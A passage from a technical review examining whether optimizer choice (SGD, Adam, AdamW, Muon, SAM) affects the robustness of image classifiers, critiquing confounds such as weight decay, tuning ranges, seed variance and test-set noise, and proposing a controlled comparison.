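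The optimizers rank in the same order by margin as by accuracy on corrupted images. But the margin, like the Lipschitz bound in the seven-dataset study, changes with the scale of the scores, and a five percent difference in scale would account for Muon's lead over Adam in margin.

Muon also spreads a layer's activity over more directions. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions a layer uses, averaged 6.88 over the layers of ViT-S with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues connect this to how well the features transfer to new tasks. They froze each network and trained a new last layer on satellite images, flowers, food and cars, and Muon did best on all four for both networks. Effective rank poorly predicts how SGD and Adam compare, though. On ViT-S, SGD had nearly twice Adam's effective rank but was 2.4 points worse on food, 4.4 points worse on cars and about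 equal on the rest.

### The margin theorem

The theory behind the larger margins concerns a linear classifier whose classes form $m$ groups of $n$, much as dog breeds form one group and car models another. Each class has a single input vector with two nonzero entries, one of size $a$ shared by the whole group and one of size $b \ge a$ unique to the class. The weights start at zero, the steps are infinitesimally small, and there is no momentum, so Adam becomes signGD. Both $m$ and $n$ grow large at the same rate.

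Because the problem is symmetric, two numbers describe the classifier throughout training. One, $u$, is the correct class's lead over another class of its group, and the other, $v$, measures how strongly the classifier separates the groups. Their ratio is constant under two of the optimizers:

$$\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2 n}{b^2}}, \qquad \left(\frac{v}{u}\right)_{\text{Adam}} = 1 + \frac{an}{b} .$$

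A classifier with a large ratio lowers its loss mainly by telling groups apart, so at a given training loss it has a smaller margin, which is its lead inside each group. Muon's ratio is always smaller than Adam's. Under gradient descent the ratio changes during training, but it stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small. Muon therefore has the largest average margin of the three at equal training loss. With $a = b$ and $m = n = 100$, the ratios are about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam, and at a loss of 0.1 the margins are about 10.5 and 6.9.

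A larger margin in this model doesn't mean that an attacker has to work harder. Take two classes of the same group. Under all three optimizers, their weight vectors differ by some amount $c$ on the correct class's own entry and by $-c$ on the other's. The correct class then leads by $bc$, the difference between the weight vectors has length $c\sqrt2$, and the boundary between the two classes lies at a distance of

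$$\frac{bc}{c\sqrt2} = \frac{b}{\sqrt2}$$

from the input. The size of $c$ cancels, and with it the advantage in margin. Boundaries between groups are never closer than this under gradient descent or Muon, so the two classifiers withstand exactly the same $\ell_2$ attacks at every stage of training. Adam's group boundaries lie at a distance of $(a+b)/2$, which is smaller than $b/\sqrt2$ only if $a$ is below about $0.41\,b$. The theorem is correct about scores, but it gives Muon a robustness advantage over Adam only when the shared signal is weak, and none over gradient descent.

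### Weight decay and batch size in adversarial training

In adversarial training, the training settings can matter more than the method. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings used by 21 published methods on CIFAR-10. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, batch sizes ran from 32 to 256, and training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs. They then varied one setting at a time, with attacks limited to an $\ell_\infty$ size of $8/255$.

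Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Most of the other adjustments they tested had much smaller effects. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less certain answers, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.7 points on ResNet-18, and raising the learning rate gradually at the start changed it by less than half a point. If a new method uses a weight decay of 0.0005 and its competitor uses 0.0002, that difference could account for the entire reported improvement. Pang and colleagues also found that two influential implementations differed in weight decay, the random starting point of the attack and the handling of batch normalization, which together changed robust accuracy by about 5 points.

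The change from 0.0001 to 0.0005 is a fivefold increase in weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 shrinks a weight by about 0.05 percent per step. Without new gradients, the weight would fall by a factor of $e$ in 2,000 steps, about five epochs at a batch size of 128. At 0.0001 the same decline takes 26 epochs, so the network keeps what it fitted early in training for five times as long, including details of the attacked training images that don't help on test images.

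This agrees with the training curves. A smaller weight decay made the networks learn faster, but robust overfitting also began sooner. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began didn't remove the difference, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network.

Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate has an effect of similar size. The accuracies below are for ten-step PGD on WRN-34-10, a 34-layer residual network ten times as wide as the standard one.

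| Batch size | Clean (%), rate 0.1 | PGD (%), rate 0.1 | PGD (%), scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84.20 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
| 128 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 86.21 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 86.29 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

When the batch size increased from 128 to 512, clean accuracy barely changed, but robust accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of that drop, as Kamath and colleagues had found in ordinary training. Weight decay may again be part of the reason. A batch four times as large gives a quarter as many steps per epoch, so at the same learning rate, weight decay shrinks the weights a quarter as much per epoch. Scaling the learning rate restores the original amount.

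### Adam in adversarial training

Pang and colleagues also compared optimizers on ResNet-18. SGD with momentum reached 82.52 percent clean accuracy and 48.51 percent under AutoAttack. Adam reached 83.20 and 44.04 percent, and AdamW reached 81.68 and 42.39 percent. Adam's clean accuracy was slightly higher than SGD's, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain its 4.5-point deficit under attack. *Generalist++* later found a similar drop in accuracy under attack when Adam replaced SGD in the networks trained on attacked images.

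Both studies started Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, which also weakens the decay in AdamW, because AdamW's decay per step is the learning rate times the weight decay. If Pang and colleagues left the weight decay at their default of 0.0005, AdamW shrank the weights by only 0.000005 percent per step, about ten thousand times less than SGD with momentum did at the same setting. Too little decay hurts this kind of training. Adam with an L2 penalty doesn't have this problem, and it was 1.7 points more robust than AdamW, but still well behind SGD.

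### Muon in adversarial training

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* compares SGD, AdamW and Muon on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Each network trains for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128. Ten-step PGD with an adaptive step size creates the training images. The attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $8/255$, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 or an $\ell_1$ limit of 12. The table shows networks trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, at the checkpoint with the best $\ell_\infty$ robustness on validation images. Each cell lists SGD, then AdamW, then Muon. PreActResNet-18 has 11 million weights, WRN-34-20 has 193 million, and ViT-L has 303 million.

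| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.60 / 65.18 / 78.04 | 45.81 / 39.64 / 43.86 |
| WRN-34-10 | 80.02 / 69.92 / 83.16 | 44.11 / 42.47 / 46.71 |
| WRN-34-20 | 75.98 / 73.37 / 82.13 | 41.12 / 42.59 / 46.58 |
| ViT-B | 64.65 / 17.93 / 60.66 | 30.97 / 12.12 / 30.36 |
| ViT-L | 70.15 / 16.98 / 60.42 | 34.26 / 12.85 / 31.79 |

Muon beat AdamW everywhere and SGD on the two wide residual networks. SGD was ahead on the smallest network and on both transformers. AdamW came close to random guessing on the transformers, although it is the usual optimizer for them in ordinary training and did well there for Ruan and colleagues. Its settings are therefore the likelier culprit, but on ViT-L it failed even with a separate learning rate and weight decay. (The study gives one initial learning rate for all convolutional networks, 1.0.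 AdamW would move every weight by about 1 per step at that rate, so its runs presumably used another.)

The SGD baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues trained the same WRN-34-10 with SGD against attacks of the same size and got 86.07 percent clean accuracy and 52.19 percent under AutoAttack. Their AutoAttack accuracy is 8 points above this study's SGD result and 5.5 above its Muon result. In this study, SGD's robustness also fell as the residual networks grew, whereas Pang and colleagues' wide network was more robust than their ResNet-18. Muon's lead of 2.6 points on WRN-34-10 could come from a training recipe that suits SGD badly. The study reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

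For networks trained on $\ell_1$ attacks, the choice of checkpoint distorts the comparison. WRN-34-10 trained with SGD had 33.27 percent accuracy under $\ell_1$ attack at its "best" checkpoint and 51.04 percent at the end of training. The "best" checkpoint was selected by $\ell_\infty$ robustness, which evidently picked a poorly trained early version with 47.59 percent clean accuracy. Muon's lead is 20 points at the selected checkpoint but 7 points at the last one.

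Two results are less sensitive to such choices. In black-box tests, where the attacker built perturbations on an ordinary ResNet, the $\ell_\infty$-trained WRN-34-10 networks were 3.3 to 3.6 points less accurate under transferred PGD than on clean images, whichever optimizer trained them. Muon's lead under transfer therefore comes almost entirely from its higher clean accuracy. Muon also learned faster when PreActResNet-18 was trained on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. Counting only images classified correctly under all the attack types, it reached about 40 to 44 percent accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, when SGD was still at 25 to 35 percent. By the end of training, both were near 40 percent.

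Muon doesn't prevent robust overfitting. A WRN-34-20 trained on the same mixture was robust to all attack types on 39.15 percent of images at its best checkpoint but on 11.10 percent at the end of training, because its $\ell_1$ robustness collapsed.

SAM, which trains for flat minima, did better than Muon by the end of training. On WRN-34-10 with the same mixture, SAM scored 40.64 percent at its best checkpoint and 40.52 at its last, against 37.89 and 37.09 for Muon. With $\ell_\infty$ training, Muon's best checkpoint was slightly ahead, at 46.71 percent against 46.08 for SAM, but by the last checkpoint Muon had dropped to 43.81 while SAM was at 46.20.

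SAM adds little training time here, because ten-step adversarial training already needs about eleven gradients per update and SAM adds only one. One $\ell_2$ run on WRN-34-10 took 67,741 seconds with SAM, about 12 percent longer than the 60,415 seconds with Muon. On WRN-34-20, Muon took about one percent longer than SGD.

### A ceiling on the weights

The theory in the same study concerns the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A Muon step has a spectral norm of about 1 times the learning rate, and weight decay shrinks the matrix by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, so

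$$\|W_{t+1}\| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W_t\| + \eta\,(1+\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the Newton–Schulz approximation. The norm can never rise above the larger of its starting value and $(1+\varepsilon)/\lambda$. Because small layer norms limit how much a network amplifies a perturbation, a ceiling on them would help robustness if it were low enough.

Muon's ceiling on layer norms was too high to constrain the networks in these experiments. At a weight decay of 0.0005 the ceiling is above 2,000, while the largest layer norms were between about 1 and 55. AdamW's cap on the size of each weight also implies a ceiling, though a looser one. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest norms of the three optimizers and the lowest robustness. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value tracked robustness better, staying near 5 for SGD and Muon and rising to about 50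 for AdamW within 30 epochs, but this is a correlation across three optimizers on one network.

A second theorem bounds how much the adversarial loss falls per step by the sum of the gradient's singular values. The study presents this as a stronger guarantee than SGD's, but Muon's step is also longer. In the two-by-two example, Muon's step has length $\sqrt2\,\eta$ and lowers the loss by $2.02\,\eta$ to first order. A plain gradient step of the same length lowers it by about $2.83\,\eta$, so the theorem doesn't explain Muon's faster start.

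On ImageNet, the optimizers ranked differently than on the wide CIFAR-10 networks. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks and tested it on 2,000 validation images. At the best checkpoint, the SGD-trained model withstood all attack types on 20.17 percent of images, compared with 16.21 percent for Muon and 2.49 percent for AdamW. Clean accuracies were 56.02, 48.44 and 42.43 percent, respectively. SGD used an initial learning rate of 1.0, while Muon and AdamW used 0.0001. If weight decay was 0.0005, as on CIFAR-10, it would have shrunk the Muon and AdamW weights by less than 2 percent over the run of about a million steps. SGD's weights would have shrunk that much in about 40 steps, even without momentum. The researchers attribute Muon's deficit to tuning, and such weak weight decay would support that explanation.

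## What the comparisons held equal and what they did not

Each of the thirteen comparisons in the table was designed to vary a training choice, but in nearly all of them something else changed too.

| Case | Varied | Held equal | Changed alongside, or left open | Measure of robustness | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, seven datasets | SGD, Adam, RMSProp | Network, 200 epochs, no weight decay | Only the learning rate was tuned | Noise, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks | SGD more robust |
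| Ma and colleagues, three frequencies | Gradient descent, signGD | Data, starting weights, learning rate | Number of steps | Worst-case $\ell_2$ risk | Gradient descent more robust |
| Yao and colleagues | Batch size | Network, final loss of 0.001 or less | Number of updates, probably the ratio of learning rate to batch size | One-step attack | Small batches more robust |
| Kamath and colleagues | Batch size | Epochs, ratio of learning rate to batch size | Number of updates | FGSM and PGD | Almost no effect |
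| Zimmer and Karame | Learning rate | Network, batch size, weight decay | Clean accuracy, by 12 points | Transfer and query attacks | Large rates worse under transfer, better under query |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Learning rate | Perfect fit to the training set | Accuracy on data that keep the cue | Test data without the cue | Large rates more robust |
| Wei and colleagues | SGD, SAM | Epochs, learning rate, weight decay | Two gradients per step, size of output scores | PGD with small limits | SAM more robust |
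| Miller and colleagues | Learning rate, momentum, weight decay, epochs | Dataset, type of network | ID accuracy, which the fitted line accounts for | Rebuilt test sets | No effect beyond ID accuracy |
| Naganuma and colleagues | SGD variants, RMSProp, Adam | Network, search ranges | How well the shared ranges suited each optimizer | OOD accuracy | SGD with momentum mostly ahead |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | SGD, Adam | Pretrained network, selection rule | SGD barely tuned on text | Worst-group accuracy | Adam ahead on text |
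| Kumar and colleagues | SGD, AdamW | Epochs, six learning rates each | Weight decay, distance the first layer moved | OOD accuracy | AdamW ahead until SGD froze the first layer |
| Ruan and colleagues | SGD, Adam, Muon | Epochs, learning-rate grid | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | Muon ahead on the transformer, level with SGD on the ResNet |
| *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* | SGD, AdamW, Muon | Epochs, batch size, training attacks | How well the recipe suited each optimizer | AutoAttack | SGD or Muon ahead, depending on the network |

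No optimizer does best in every row. Some of this disagreement is real, because adversarial attacks and camera changes test different kinds of robustness. But much of it could come from differences between the experiments that have little to do with the optimizer.

### Tuning effort

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues argue that the search space may be the most important single factor behind published optimizer rankings. Their proof that Adam can imitate SGD with momentum shows why. Set Adam's averaging constants to $\beta_1 = \beta$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, and its learning rate to $\eta\delta(1-\beta^t)/(1-\beta)$. With $u_t$ the momentum sum, Adam's step becomes

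$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{u_t}{1 + |g_t|/\delta} .$$

Adam's step is within 1 percent of a momentum step if the stability constant $\delta$ is a hundred times the size of the gradient, but if $\delta$ is tiny, Adam rescales each weight's update as usual.

Adam's learning rate has to grow with $\delta$. To imitate momentum SGD with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, Adam needs a learning rate about equal to $\delta$, so at $\delta = 1$ it is a thousand times the usual 0.001. Raising $\delta$ while keeping the learning rate near its default would produce only undertrained networks, so Choi and colleagues searched over the ratio of the learning rate to $\delta$.

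"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" reran the CIFAR-10 experiment in which Wilson and colleagues had found higher test error for adaptive methods. Tuning only the initial learning rate reproduced that result. When momentum and $\delta$, the constant added to the denominator of Adam's update, were also tuned, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. But the final search range for Adam's $\delta$ ran from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$, where Adam is almost identical to momentum SGD, so this result doesn't show that Adam's per-parameter rescaling of the gradient is harmless. Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence. It kept the original values of Adam's other settings and tuned only the learning-rate schedule, and the test errors again agreed within the error bars.

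Choi and colleagues didn't measure robustness, but their search ranges are relevant to the studies that did. On Fashion-MNIST, where SGD led Adam by 17 points under attack, their final range for $\delta$ was $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, while Ma and colleagues used the default of $10^{-8}$. Several values in that range might give the same clean accuracy but different robust accuracy, so Adam's robustness on this dataset may depend on which value is used.

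Searching the same range of learning rates for every optimizer doesn't tune them equally, because the same learning rate has a different effect in each one. Choi and colleagues ran a wide search for each optimizer, narrowed it, and checked that the best values were away from the edges of the range. Their final range for plain SGD on Fashion-MNIST was 0.01 to 1, whereas the range that Naganuma and colleagues used for every optimizer went no higher than 0.01.

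### Weight decay and the number of updates

As in adversarial training, the same weight-decay coefficient can regularize SGD far more than AdamW. If no new gradients arrive, decay multiplies a weight over a whole run by about

$$\exp\Big(-c\,\lambda \sum_t \eta_t\Big),$$

where $c$ is 1 for plain SGD and AdamW and $1/(1-\beta)$ for SGD with momentum. Take 10,000 steps with $\lambda = 0.0005$. At a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, SGD shrinks the weight to 0.7 percent of its starting value. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks it by half a percent. AdamW would need a coefficient of 0.5 to match.

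The seven-dataset and batch-size studies avoided this problem by switching weight decay off. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of the gap between Adam and SGD, also left it out of the main experiments but repeated some of them with a decay that didn't depend on the learning rate. Adam still gained on SGD as batches grew. Adding similar repeats to the robustness studies would take little extra work.

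Runs with different batch sizes can't have both the same number of epochs and the same number of updates. Comparing them once with equal epochs and once with equal updates shows which of the two matters.

Training length also affects comparisons made at the same batch size. Zhang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k for 1, 4 and 16 epochs, and the gap in training loss between optimizers shrank toward zero with more epochs, regardless of which optimizer had the lower loss at first. A robustness gap measured after a short run may therefore reflect training speed.

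### Architecture, data and batch size

To test how much the network matters, Zhang and colleagues converted a ResNet-50 step by step into a network resembling ConvNeXt. They first replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which uses the statistics of each example instead of the mini-batch. Next, they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it, and finally applied each convolution filter to only one input channel. They trained every version for one epoch on ImageNet-21k with batches of 1,024, and tuned learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. The last column is Adam's training loss minus SGD's, divided by Adam's, so a positive value means SGD had the lower loss.

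| Network | Adam loss | SGD loss | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | +13.0 |
| With layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 | +7.3 |
| With GELU as well | 6.275 | 6.306 | −0.5 |
| With single-channel filters as well | 6.071 | 6.791 | −11.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | −15.5 |

The same changes barely move the gap when made one at a time. It is 7.3 percent with layer normalization alone, 10.0 with GELU alone and 10.9 with single-channel filters alone. (The paper's figures for the last two are 11.16 and 12.23 because they are divided by SGD's loss.) The separate effects add up to about 11 points, but making the changes together moved the gap by 25. Testing an optimizer on one network and then adjusting for the network's components therefore wouldn't work.

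The data also affect which optimizer does better. A small language-model architecture trained on human DNA reached a lower loss with Adam than with SGD at every batch size from 1 upward, while a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k reached a lower loss with SGD even at a batch size of 65,536. Earlier researchers had found a large advantage for Adam on a version of ImageNet with a few very common classes and many rare ones. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result, then modernized the transformer and limited the size of its gradients, which removed about 93 percent of the gap.

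One layer can account for most of an optimizer's effect. In a language model with 50 million weights, training only the output layer with Adam and the rest with SGD closed 69 percent of the gap in training loss between SGD and Adam. Using Adam only for the embedding layer closed 33 percent. In the fine-tuning experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the first layer was the important one.

All these gaps are in training loss. They can look like robustness gaps when a study gives each optimizer the same budget and reports only accuracy on altered data, as Ruan and colleagues did for corrupted images.

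### Output scores and weak attacks

The size of a network's output scores affects Lipschitz bounds, margins and input curvature, and it can also make a gradient attack fail. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to the wrong class's probability, which is 0.018 when the right class leads by 4 points. Multiplying the scores by five would cut that probability to 0.000000002 without changing any prediction.

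A weak attack can produce a gap about as large as the gaps that the studies attribute to training. Yao and colleagues ran three attacks on one CIFAR-10 network with the same $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.02, and the network's accuracy was 29.64, 15.25 and 4.46 percent. That 25-point spread is almost as large as the difference they found between batches of 16 and 2,048 at the same limit. Using AutoAttack reduces this problem, and testing with random noise avoids it.

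### Differences between seeds

Networks trained identically can still differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data from the training distribution. They argue that two identically trained models should fail in the same way if a shift conflicts with what they learned from the training data, but in different ways if the training data don't determine the behaviour.

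The 50 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, differed only in random seed. The 30 copies of a larger BiT network were fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint, with different seeds and types of random initialization. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in parentheses. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
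|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied over twenty times as much across seeds on pixelated images as on clean ones. Clean accuracy didn't predict which networks would do well on corrupted images, since every confidence interval for the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on a corruption included zero. Matching two optimizers on clean accuracy therefore doesn't control for seed differences in accuracy on corrupted images.

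Natural shift produced less variation. On ObjectNet, the spread was still larger than if errors were distributed randomly among the networks ($p = 0.002$ for ResNet-50), but on ImageNet it was not ($p = 0.203$). D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease, and the networks' results varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

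Three runs per optimizer, the usual number in these studies, are too few to detect small gaps under such conditions. With a standard deviation of $s$ and $n$ runs each, the difference between two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For pixelated images and three runs, that is 2.0 points. It would take 12 runs per optimizer for a two-point difference to be twice its standard error. Averaging over many corruptions reduces the problem, and Ruan and colleagues' runs varied by only about 0.2 points on such an average.

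Medical imaging has the same problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86 percent of its classification papers had more than a 5 percent probability of falsely claiming an improvement. The estimate left out differences between seeds, and the paper uses simulations to show how including them raises the evidence needed to claim an improvement.

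### Sampling noise and paired tests

A small test set adds a second source of error. With the same default settings and 1,000 images per experiment, Zimmer and Karame measured accuracies of 0.26 and 0.29 under the query attack. Treat each figure as one network's accuracy on 1,000 images. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/1000}$, about 0.014 for both, and the standard error of the difference is

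$$\sqrt{0.0139^2 + 0.0143^2} \approx 0.020 .$$

The gap of 0.03 is about 1.5 standard errors, and gaps that size often arise by chance. A third experiment with the same settings gave 0.34, which is 3.9 standard errors above 0.26, so the choice of images alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Other things that varied between the experiments, such as the seed or the attack's randomness, probably contributed.

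The calculation treats the two samples as independent. If both networks face the same images, a paired test is more sensitive, because images that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the first network gets right and $c$ the number that only the second does. The gap in standard errors is then about

$$\frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}} .$$

If the two networks' results were unrelated, the first alone would succeed on about 185 images and the second alone on about 215, and the three-point gap would again be 1.5 standard errors. If the networks mostly succeeded on the same images, with $b = 35$ and $c = 65$, the same gap would be 3 standard errors.

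A paired test on images shows only whether these two networks differ. Going by the standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues found, two ResNet-50 networks trained with the same recipe typically differ by about 3.4 points on pixelated images. That is more than 13 standard errors on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so the test would show a clear difference even between two seeds of one optimizer. Comparing optimizers requires treating each training run as a single observation.

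### A comparison that would isolate the optimizer

No study in the table combines all the controls these problems require. A suitable experiment comparing SGD and Adam on ordinarily trained image classifiers would go as follows.

1. Choose the attack or shift before the main runs, and set its size on pilot networks so that accuracy is well above zero and well below clean accuracy. State the smallest difference that would matter, such as two points.
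2. Train a convolutional network and a transformer at three batch sizes, and report each combination separately, since the better optimizer may change between them.
3. Tune learning rate, schedule, momentum and decoupled weight decay separately for each optimizer, with equal numbers of trials. Widen any range whose best value lies at its edge. Keep $\delta$ small enough that Adam still rescales its updates, and select settings by clean accuracy on validation images.
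4. Retrain the selected settings with 12 new seeds per optimizer. Give each SGD run and its Adam partner the same starting weights and order of examples.
5. Repeat these runs with four times as many epochs, to see whether the gap was only a difference in training speed.
6. Test every network on the same clean, noisy, attacked and naturally shifted images, and save the result for each image. Record weight norms and the typical lead of the top score.
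7. Compare the optimizers at equal clean accuracy. Plotting robust against clean accuracy for the tuning runs gives a trend for each optimizer, so nobody has to stop a run early to make the accuracies match. Then compute the gap for each pair of seeds and use the spread of those gaps as the measure of uncertainty.
8. Raise Adam's $\delta$ in steps, retuning the learning rate each time. If rescaling makes networks fragile, robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy should move gradually toward SGD's. Naganuma and colleagues saw such a movement in accuracy on shifted data, though over a narrow range of $\delta$.

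Two networks, two optimizers and three batch sizes give the experiment 12 combinations. Choi and colleagues found that fewer than 20 trials often gave results similar to their full search when the search ranges were well chosen. With 20 tuning runs and 12 final runs for each combination, the experiment needs 384 training runs, not counting the longer runs and the $\delta$ sweep. By comparison, Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models.
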